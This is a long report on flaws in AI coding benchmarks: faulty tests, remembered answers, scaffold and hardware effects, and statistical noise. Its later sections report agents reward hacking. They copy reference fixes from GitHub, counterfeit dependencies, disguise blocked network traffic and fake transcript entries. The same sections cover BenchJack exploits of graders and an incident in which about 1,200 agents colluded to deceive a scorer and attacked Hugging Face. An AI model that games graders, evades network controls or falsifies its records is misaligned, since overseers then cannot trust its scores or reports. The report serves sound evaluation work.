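Some wrong verdicts came from the software that reads the test results. It extracts test names from a log, and when a name and its result were on separate lines, it could record a comment as the name. Yu and colleagues found that such errors had affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. After correcting both problems, they reclassified 169 passing patches as failures, and 11 of the 45 systems on the leaderboard changed rank. The scores changed only modestly, with the top two systems falling from 55% and 54.2% to 53.6% each.

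*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest audit of passing patches, used an AI agent to compare each patch with the task's requirements and write tests for anything the patch seemed to have missed. A test counted only if the gold patch passed it and the system's patch failed it. A second agent then checked whether the task required the behavior being tested, without using the gold patch to decide.

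On SWE-bench Verified, 61 of 805 passing patches (7.6%) failed this audit, close to the 11% Wang and colleagues had estimated with different systems and methods. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, 219 of 751 failed (29.2%), which would lower the resolve rate from 51.4% to 36.4%. The figure was 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose makers wrote the tasks and tests from scratch.

The DeepSWE result raises doubts about OpenAI's proposal that experienced developers write new tests specifically for models. Writing tests from scratch avoids inheriting a pull request's gaps, but developers must still anticipate every way a solution might fail. One DeepSWE task adds a way to replace selected elements of a list. Its tests always copy from a separate list, so they didn't catch a bug in a patch that appeared when a list was copied into itself in reverse order. However, the benchmarks aren't directly comparable,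 because the audits covered different models and DeepSWE's tasks are long, with more requirements to miss.

Yao and colleagues also tried SWE-ABS, an existing method that strengthens a benchmark's tests before any system has submitted a patch. On three of the benchmarks, it caught only 9.9% of the patches their audit had rejected. Many mistakes depend on how a particular patch is written, so test authors have trouble anticipating them.

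Their audit relies on AI judgments, though, some of which are uncertain. A simpler version, which reused tests written for one patch on others, rejected 1,863 patches, but the full audit rejected only half of them. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. Extra tests can't establish whether a patch is right if the description doesn't make clear what the software should do. Wang and colleagues had much the same difficulty with their 51 undecided patches.

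Grading errors affect some systems more than others. When Wang and colleagues removed every patch that behaved differently from the gold patch, one agent's lead over another shrank from 7.2 points to 2.2. That correction is extreme, since some of those patches were probably fine. Grading with the projects' full test suites left all three agents in the same order. For these agents, the grading errors cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the ranking.

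### Repairing SWE-Bench Pro

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro shows how much of this a benchmark's maintainers can fix. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work at Scale AI, which made the benchmark, combined automated checks with expert review. In one check, an AI agent compared each task's instruction with its tests and gold patch, without running anything. In another, they ran four agent set-ups on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. Together these two checks flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the flags and rejected those on 45 tasks.

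The engineers required each instruction to state any behavior that the gold patch adds and a hidden test checks, without explaining how the patch achieves it. They generally discarded tasks with faulty tests, and did not change tests to match instructions or instructions to match faulty tests. A final review led to smaller changes across the whole set.

| Main fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
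|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't state | Correct work fails | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Correct work fails | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or container is faulty | Correct work fails | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are inadequate | Incomplete work passes | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |
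| **Total** | | **391** | **89** |

The total of 480 is two-thirds of the original 731 tasks, but that doesn't mean two-thirds were unusable. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests. Another 15 tasks got reworded instructions that fixed no fault. These changes are one reason the share is so much higher than OpenAI's 30%.

To check a rewritten instruction, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, write a solution from the instruction alone. They added the new wording to the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that the instruction gives enough information, though not that it avoids giving too much. A model's success would be weaker evidence, because the model might remember the original fix.

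One repaired task involves vuls, a security scanner that had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the application's folder name instead. Agents sensibly reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". Every set-up tried on the old version failed. Once the instruction specified removing the ".app" ending, all five systems tried on the new version passed.

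The grading software also rejected some correct patches because they changed a sample settings file that the hidden tests needed to change too. The grader couldn't apply its own changes on top of the agent's, so it recorded a failure without evaluating the code. On the old version, 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 failed this way, and none did after the repair.

On the repaired benchmark, V2, the best system solved all but four of 642 tasks (99.4%). Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions and found that every set-up had failed 18 of them before the repair. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Most of those 18 failures came from missing information, though they had looked like a limit on what the models could do. The best score OpenAI had reported on the old version was 80.3%. The repair doesn't account for the whole rise, since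 V2 has fewer tasks and some of the systems tested on it are newer.

A score near 100% is good evidence that the tests rarely reject correct work, since otherwise no system could pass nearly all of them, but lenient tests also produce high scores, so the score can't show that the tests catch incomplete work. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests, including one where a data store that never saved anything would pass, but they strengthened the tests of only one task. The audit by Yao and colleagues covered the original tasks, so it doesn't show how many incomplete patches still pass in V2.

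### Why some faults appear late

OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though people had carefully reviewed it. It is hard to tell from reading a task how its tests will grade solutions that nobody has written yet. When SWE-Bench Pro was repaired, a check based on agents' failures flagged 39 tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed. Some faults became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

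Nadgir and colleagues found that grading errors mattered more as agents improved on CORE-Bench, a benchmark where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Early agents often got stuck installing old software with conflicting versions and never reached the final question, so errors in the answer key hardly affected their scores. Stronger agents installed the software, ran the code and reported results, but the grader sometimes marked correct results as wrong.

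The researchers used a language model to search the agents' logs and read the incorrect runs themselves. They checked whether agents marked as failing had actually done the work correctly, and whether those marked as successful had run the paper's code or found the answer some other way. Of the 15 tasks with errors, seven had grading faults, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or mistaken questions, and one had a wrong answer key, which gave the lowest value on a chart when the question asked for the highest.

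In another task, the correct answer varied from run to run. The benchmark's makers had run the code three times and got the same answer each time. Several agents later failed the task without any visible mistake. A single failure would have looked like an agent's error, but several led the researchers to run the code twice more, and they found that the result could change.

Stronger agents also found shortcuts. The answer to one question was the label of the blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the plotting software's default color order. The answer to another was the number of replies that had defended a study's original methods, which an agent could find by counting rows in a data file without reproducing anything. Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks and edited 15, and they expect to find more faults because some appear only in particular runs.

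### What would settle the matter

Most of these audits measure only one of the two errors, and they don't all count the same thing. OpenAI counted faulty tasks, while Wang, Yao and their colleagues counted wrongly accepted patches. Their percentages can't simply be added or subtracted, because a system can fail a faulty task with a patch that really is wrong. To correct a score, one needs two shares for the same system on the same tasks:

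corrected score = score × (1 − share of passing patches that are wrong) + (100 − score) × share of failing patches that are right

Yao and colleagues' runs on SWE-bench Verified had a resolve rate of 80.5%. Removing the 7.6% of passing patches that they judged wrong lowers it to 74.4%. That correction assumes that every failing patch was wrong. If a quarter of the failing patches were correct, the corrected rate would be 79.3%, close to the original.

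The direct way to find what share of passing patches are wrong and what share of failing patches are right is to review random samples of both from each system. Reviewers who don't know the original verdicts would judge each patch against the instruction alone. They would need the option to mark a patch "undecided", and a task whose patches often get that mark needs a clearer description or should be dropped. Publishing the reviewers' verdict on each patch would let others check their work.

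The samples would have to be fairly large. If reviewers found 8 wrong patches among 100 passing ones, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. That range is narrow enough to show whether a grader is roughly sound, but far too wide to separate two systems whose scores differ by a point. Maintainers would also need to repeat the review when much stronger systems arrive, because those systems will write solutions of kinds that the tests have never been used to grade.

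## Whether a score reflects skill, remembered answers or a fooled grader

A correct patch doesn't show how the model arrived at it. The model may have worked out the fix, remembered it from training, or found it online during the test. Models also sometimes pass without a correct patch by interfering with the grading.

Buyers mostly want to know how a model will do on their own code. Nobody has published fixes for a company's open bugs, so a model can't recall them or look them up. A score that depended on recalled or looked-up fixes will overstate how well the model will do there, and a pass that came from fooling the grader is no evidence that the model can fix bugs.

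Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* that people often use "contamination" for several of these problems at once, although each needs its own evidence. For each of nine benchmark set-ups, they checked whether models could have trained on the answers, whether agents could have looked them up, and whether the test software had leaked them. They couldn't rule out any of these 27 possibilities, but they confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all caused by the test software.

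### Answers seen in training

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified and found that all three could reproduce parts of some fixes or task descriptions word for word. It published one example for each model, and the examples differ in how much the remembered text would help in a test.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the complete fix for the Django username task when given only the task's ID. The bug report had suggested starting the pattern with `\A`, but the model started it with `^`, as the gold patch does, so it was drawing on more than the report.

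GPT-5.2 was given part of the issue text for another Django task, about logins that supply no username, and produced the same new condition as the gold patch. OpenAI calls the output the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition a few lines too early. A Django site can identify people by email address instead of username, and the recalled version exits before reaching the code that handles this, so it would reject some valid logins.

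Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, so they come from the old version of the file, which every system receives at the start of the task anyway.

A model can also learn an answer without seeing the benchmark. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue text doesn't explicitly ask for. While reasoning about the task, GPT-5.2 noted that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1, which is in the project's public release notes. Keeping the benchmark's files out of the training data would not have prevented this.

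None of these examples shows how much scores rose. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks the models could recall. GPT-5 also had the answers in front of it while it asked its questions, and an agent taking the test gets no such help. Most importantly, memory raises a score only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed:

inflation in points = 100 × (passes that depended on memory) ÷ (tasks attempted)

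The probe can show that a model recalls 100 of the 500 fixes, but not how much memory raised its score. If the model would have solved 90 of those 100 tasks anyway, memory adds 10 passes, or 2 percentage points, but if it would have solved only 30, memory adds 70 passes, or 14 percentage points.

The closest available figure for how many tasks GPT-5.2 solved from memory is 31, the number of nearly impossible tasks it solved. If it needed memory for all 31, memory added 6.2 points to its score. The true effect could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the required names, or larger, because memory may also have made the difference on some ordinary tasks.

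In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tried to tell recall from reasoning by giving Claude Opus 4.6 each of nine tasks in five separate sessions. Three of the tasks were OpenAI's examples. For each of the two Django examples, the model wrote the same patch every time, in under six seconds and with no visible reasoning. On the Astropy task, it began with an analysis, and its patches varied. Identical patches for the username bug are weak evidence of memory, since the fix changes two lines and the bug report nearly spells it out. The Astropy result fits the suspicion that the deleted lines Opus 4.5 recalled would have been little use.

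In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asked which files the fix would change. The models named every changed file for 63% to 65% of the issues in Verified, but for only 12% in BeetleBox, a collection of bugs from other projects, and 8% to 19% of recent issues from SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new tasks.

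The researchers say the models were almost six times better at finding files on Verified than on BeetleBox, and about three times better than on SWE-rebench. The models did not try to fix anything. Prathifkumar and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to find the files from the issue text alone, so the models had probably seen the tasks. But Yang and colleagues found that 32% of the Verified issues they checked name at least one of the changed files. The projects also differ, and naming every file is easier when a fix touches only one or two. If naming one correct file is enough, the advantage over BeetleBox falls to about 1.6 times.

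Yang and colleagues designed their own test to remove such differences. They paired each Verified task with a bug fix from the same project but outside SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be similar in size and made within a year of each other, and their issues had to be similar in length. They dropped every pair in which either issue included a file name, which left 100 pairs. They then gave GPT-4.1 each issue and let it name up to three files.

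The model named a correct file for 71% of the Verified tasks and 61% of the matched ones. The 95% interval for that 10-point gap runs from −3 to +23, so the data are consistent with a large advantage on benchmark tasks or with no advantage. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had a 7-point gap with a similarly wide interval.

Yang and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of no effect. With 100 pairs from ten projects, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The matched bugs were also public and older than GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so a model that had memorized the whole history of Django would do equally well on both halves of a pair, with no gap between them. Clearer writing could also produce a gap without any memorization, because OpenAI's reviewers had picked the Verified issues partly for clarity.

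Yang and colleagues also tried to measure whether models could reproduce the fixes themselves, but their scoring program missed most of the answers that did. Human reviewers found five such answers, and the program had caught one of them. The researchers drew no conclusion from that part of the study.

The models have certainly learned some of the answers, and in cases like `edit_only` this probably earned them a pass. But Press observes that the first models did badly on SWE-bench even though its fixes were already public, so we shouldn't assume that every exposure leads to a pass. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many passes on Verified came from remembered answers. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's probe found much less recall, and no model produced a complete gold patch.

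### Answers found during the test

Looking up answers is easier to measure than remembering them, because an evaluator can block lookups and rerun the test. The fixes for SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro tasks are on GitHub. For a time, the containers of both benchmarks also held later versions of each project's code, so an agent could find the answer without going online.

While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, word for word, on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, so it could do about two-thirds of these tasks without copying. The other 114 would add nearly 16 percentage points to a score on the full set of 731 tasks.

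Another team repaired the benchmark at about the same time and called its version SWE-Bench Pro Verified. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes. Chance differences between runs should move roughly as many tasks each way, so chance can't account for much of the 186. Some agents may also have lost access to documentation they were using legitimately, which would inflate the drop.

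In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit in which Cursor used an AI agent to read the logs of test runs. The agent concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. The model's score fell sharply once Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access. Cursor has a commercial interest in how people rank models, but its finding is of the same order as the 351 copied solutions.

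Other counts are far lower. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on their repaired benchmark with the network open, and it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs (5%). NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its AI testing center, CAISI, found successes due to cheating in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation logs and at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The models and safeguards in these tests differed from Cursor's. Because the rates vary so much, subtracting a standard amount for looked-up answers would be unfair to some models.

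If an agent looks up an existing fix for a benchmark bug, its score is not a valid prediction of how it will handle a bug nobody has fixed, whether or not the agent broke a rule. Whether the lookup counts as cheating is debatable. An engineer who finds and uses an existing fix has done the job well. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, an account by a company that develops coding models, attributes the problem partly to agents not having enough instruction about what counts as cheating.

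### Passing without solving anything

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that they had built an agent to exploit the grading of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving any tasks, the agent scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA (a test of general assistants) and 73% on OSWorld (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

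The team then automated the search with BenchJack, presented in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The program directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its weaknesses and build a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions that a model would have during a normal test. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, again without solving any tasks. It reported 219 flaws in all.

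Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark. The most damaging were in the basic design. In some benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent's changes could affect its own grade. Others accepted reports of success from software the agent could alter. Fixing individual tasks, as in the audits of faulty tests, does not remove these design flaws.

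Wang, Li and colleagues also had a second agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The four benchmarks that improved most went through further rounds of attack and repair. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of their tasks were still exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer cheat on any task in WebArena or OSWorld, though a more capable attacker might still be able to.

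Dan and colleagues found that some agents, without being told to, faked dependencies, which are packages of code written by other people that a software project relies on. The network was closed, so these agents could not download a package they needed and made a counterfeit outside the project's own files. Gemini did this on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model Inkling also did it. All of these runs passed when the grader used the agent's own container, but they failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy, because the patch did not include the counterfeit.

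Three of 642 tasks are worth about half a point. That hardly matters when comparing Gemini with Opus 5, but only two tasks separate the top two systems on that leaderboard.

### From possible cheating to actual cheating

The Berkeley results prove that an agent could get a near-perfect score by cheating, but not that any model on a leaderboard did. The researchers set out to find exploits, whereas a developer normally asks its model to solve the tasks. An entry that scored 100% with no solutions would be easy to spot. A few unearned passes among hundreds of legitimate ones would be much harder to notice, and evidence of them has to come from the records of real entries.

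IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang, Li and colleagues say that it got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project history. Without those answers, it would have scored about 61%, or somewhat more if it could have solved some of those tasks without copying.

Terminal-Bench's organizers have published a list of offenders from its leaderboard. One company had hidden encrypted solutions inside its agent. The organizers removed the entry, and the company apologized. Another company had given its agent the test files, which it called an accident. A third company's agent had sometimes fetched solutions from the internet, and the organizers changed those results to zero. In the first two cases the companies supplied the help, so the passes are not evidence about whether the model itself tends to cheat.

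*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all of the institute's own capability evaluations. In its hacking tests, all five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An attempt to cheat doesn't always produce a pass, so this rate can't simply be subtracted from a score.

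Any pass on an impossible task is unearned. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in more than half of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

Impossible tasks also led to the most elaborate known case. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed six days of events at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

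OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours they could produce the hidden strings without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the strings. They then spent much of their joint effort learning how the scorer worked and how to deceive it.

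About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about the scoring from records of other ExploitGym runs. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this, rather than stealing answers, seems to have been the main motive. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognized the attack was outside their task and unethical.

The investigation doesn't give a general rate of cheating, because it covered agents that had used the message board, and about 95% of them were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and they found errors in that analysis. Still, the case makes it hard to dismiss the Berkeley exploits as something only a researcher would look for. It also suggests that agents are more likely to look for ways to cheat when a faulty benchmark task can't be passed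 honestly.

### What the defenses leave open

New tasks are the most direct defense against remembered answers. SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench continually collect recent GitHub issues, so evaluators can test a model on bugs that people fixed after its training ended. Prathifkumar and colleagues recommend SWE-rebench for this reason. But a batch stays new only until developers train the next models, and batches can differ in difficulty. When given a list of each project's files, Claude 3.5 found all the right ones for 43% of the January 2025 issues in SWE-rebench and 28% of the September issues. Some of that difference may be chance, since one batch had 109 issues and the other had 50, but it would still be risky to compare one model's January score with another's September score. New tasks also don't prevent a model from looking up the fix, which is usually on GitHub by the time the issue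 enters the benchmark.

Private tasks keep the answers off the public internet, but an agent may still find them elsewhere. Superconductor, a company that tests coding agents on its own custom benchmark, found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 attempts by Grok 4.5. In one, the agent noticed that the feature it was supposed to build already existed in a later version of the code, and copied it. Keeping tasks private also doesn't stop an agent from fooling a weak grader, which it can do without knowing any answers.

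Closing the network prevents most lookup of answers, provided the evaluator also removes later versions of the code from the container. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to an outside site as permitted traffic, and the system blocked it. As the counterfeit packages show, an agent that can't look up an answer may try to cheat in another way. Poolside found several more kinds of cheating after it removed the leaked history. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that a closed network can't erase what a model learned in training. Closing the network also makes the test less like ordinary programming, where people look things up often.

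Grading in a clean container discards anything the agent changed outside its patch. It can't detect counterfeits inside the patch, so Dan and colleagues search for them separately. This method is also hard to apply to tasks that don't end in a patch, such as configuring a server.

Some cheating shows up only in the transcript, the record of what the agent did. NIST (2025) encourages evaluators to have AI tools search transcripts for it. Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing attempt, has an AI judge check them all, and gives no credit for a pass obtained by reward hacking. Submitters can challenge the judge's decision. This check depends on accurate transcripts, but about 7% of those that Wijk and colleagues examined from the OpenAI incident contained commands or results that the agents had faked. The fakes they found were small and obvious experiments, but the researchers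 could not rule out subtler ones. A remembered fix is even harder to catch this way, because an agent that types it from memory may leave nothing suspicious in the transcript.

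## How much of a score belongs to the model

A coding score measures a whole system: the model, a setting for how much reasoning it may do, the scaffold, the time limit, and the servers it runs on. Launch announcements often omit these details, and their tables can mix scores from different set-ups.

In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models within a week. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the tables of scores they published. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in Anthropic's and Google's tables but 68.3% in Meta's. On AutomationBench, another test of agents, it scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Google had copied its OSWorld figure from Anthropic, so the two matching scores come from a single measurement.

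A developer may tune the set-up carefully for its own new model and compare the result with older scores that rivals got with less reasoning or an older scaffold. Marie objects to this, but not to reusing published scores in general.

### Changing only the scaffold

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, a larger effect than any other choice in setting up the benchmark. One reason is that a model may handle some tools badly. Brand and Denain saw some models repeatedly fail to call the tools in their scaffold, and so fail the task even if they could have fixed the bug. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with those tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

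CAIS ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro in two scaffolds, the command-line Terminus-2 and OpenAI's own Codex. It also ran two Claude models in Terminus-2 and compared all the scores with the developers' figures.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
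| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Using Codex instead of Terminus-2 added about 4 points to the largest GPT model's score and nearly 15 to the smallest's. The smallest model did as well in Codex as the largest did in Terminus-2. The order of the leading models also depends on which set of scores is used. GPT-5.4 scores 4.3 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the developers' own figures, but Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points in the shared scaffold.

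Dan and colleagues found much smaller effects when they ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Token use varied more than accuracy for Kimi K3, which used twice as many per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi. GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

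These results differ from Epoch AI's partly because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a large gap. Kimi K3's scores differed by only 1.7 points, even though it failed 26 tasks in Pi and 15 in OpenCode. Inkling solved 21 of the 51 hard tasks in its worst scaffold and 32 in its best, a gap of 22 points.

Epoch AI says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, and both the GPT-5.4 results and Inkling's fit that pattern. Dan and colleagues removed some common causes of scaffold problems by patching the containers in which Pi or OpenCode would not install and giving an agent a second attempt if it ran out of time without passing. An evaluator who skipped those steps would probably have seen wider gaps.

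A different scaffold may change a strong model's score on an easy benchmark by only a point or two, but it may change the score of a weaker model, or one using unfamiliar tools, by ten or more, so no standard correction would be accurate for both.

One solution is to run every model in the same scaffold. SWE-bench has one leaderboard for complete systems of any design and another for models running in mini-swe-agent. Epoch AI considers a shared scaffold sufficient for comparing models, but recommends products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best systems can do. A shared scaffold can still favor some models. GPT-5.4 did worse in the shared scaffold Terminus-2 than in Codex, while Opus 4.6 scored higher in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's own test.

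### Providers, time limits and hardware

Several providers may offer the same open-weight model over the internet, and an evaluator has to choose which provider to use. Epoch AI tested how this choice affects scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and found that scores depended on the provider for every model it tried. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through two providers and below 40% through two others.

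Some providers cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests because of heavy traffic. One ignored the reasoning setting for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, which then scored the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, so the lowest scores partly measure unreliable service. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score on its own leaderboard.

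Epoch AI notes that several agents on Terminal-Bench choose or adjust the model's reasoning effort themselves, in ways an evaluator can't see or correct.

Time limits matter less, at least on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues stopped each agent after 50 minutes and graded whatever patch it had produced. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks but passed 65 of them, so more time could have raised its score by at most 13 tasks, or 2 points.

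The computer the agent works on can make a larger difference. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that it changed scores by several percentage points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources, and scores at the highest and lowest levels differed by 6 points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, it let agents solve tasks they could not solve with less.

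Terminal-Bench's organizers used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose a lower setting that left the scores unchanged. After Epoch AI overhauled its set-up for SWE-bench Verified, the same models scored significantly higher. Epoch AI's main chart now leaves out the older runs.

### How large a gap chance can produce

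Two systems in identical set-ups can still get different scores by luck. If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the usual estimate of the chance error is:

standard error in points = 100 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.8 points for a score of 80% on 500 tasks. The 95% interval is about two standard errors either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of similar tasks and that the model attempts each one once, so the interval covers chance in both the choice of tasks and the attempts.

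The difference between two independent scores has a larger error than either score alone, because both are uncertain. For two systems near 80%, that error is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points, so their scores have to differ by about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The threshold is about the same for scores near 55% on the 731 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. By that standard, Opus 4.6's 6.2-point lead in the CAIS test is probably real, while GPT-5.4's 4.3-point lead in the developers' figures could be due to chance if each figure came from a single run.

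In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary by chance between attempts. They collected 60,000 runs on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they counted. Scores still varied when they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Researchers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points, which a lucky run could produce. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the range may differ for other tasks and models, so evaluators should measure the variation in their own tests.

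Averaging several runs reduces the effect of luck in the attempts, but the score still depends on which tasks were chosen. A paired comparison, in which two systems take the same test, removes much of that effect. Tasks that both systems solve or both fail don't help show which is better, so the evaluator can set them aside and look only at the tasks that just one system solves.

Testing two scaffolds on the same tasks makes a small difference between them easier to detect. On the same 642 tasks, Kimi K3 scored 1.7 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, solving 17 tasks only in OpenCode and 6 only in Pi. If the scaffolds were equally good, each of those 23 tasks would be equally likely to be solved in either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so the paired test favors OpenCode. If each scaffold had instead received its own random set of 642 tasks, the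 same gap would have fallen just short of the 1.9 points needed for statistical significance.

The evidence is still modest, because Dan and colleagues made six comparisons of this kind for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and the chance that at least one of six tests will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck is roughly one in four. The evidence for Inkling's drop in Pi is much stronger. Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode.

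If two systems score near 80% on the same 500 tasks and their results differ on 40 of them, comparing them task by task can cut the gap needed to distinguish them from 5 percentage points to about 2.5. This requires each system's result on every task, not just the headline percentage. Dan and colleagues are releasing their per-task results.

### Publishing the best of many results

Choosing which result to publish can turn chance into an apparent improvement. Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%. It tests each on 500 tasks and publishes the highest score. On average, that score will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 2.8 percentage points, above the true rate.

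This figure assumes that the ten scores vary independently. If all the variants take the same 500 tasks, an easy set raises all ten scores together, and the developer can benefit only from luck that the variants don't share. With a correlation r between their scores, the expected inflation is:

inflation in points = 2.8 × √(1 − r)

It falls to about 1.9 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.9 points at a correlation of 0.9. Outsiders usually know neither the correlation nor the number of variants. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) therefore calculates how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand at each level of correlation.

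The correlation depends on what one treats as random. In one family of models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.46 between overall scores when they resampled individual questions, but 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. For 391 of the 394 pairs of neighboring models they examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the data did not support the claim that the higher-ranked model was better, even before accounting for hidden variants.

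### Private variants on LMArena

The best-documented case of such selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that its operator, LMArena, let developers test unreleased variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the period before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard.

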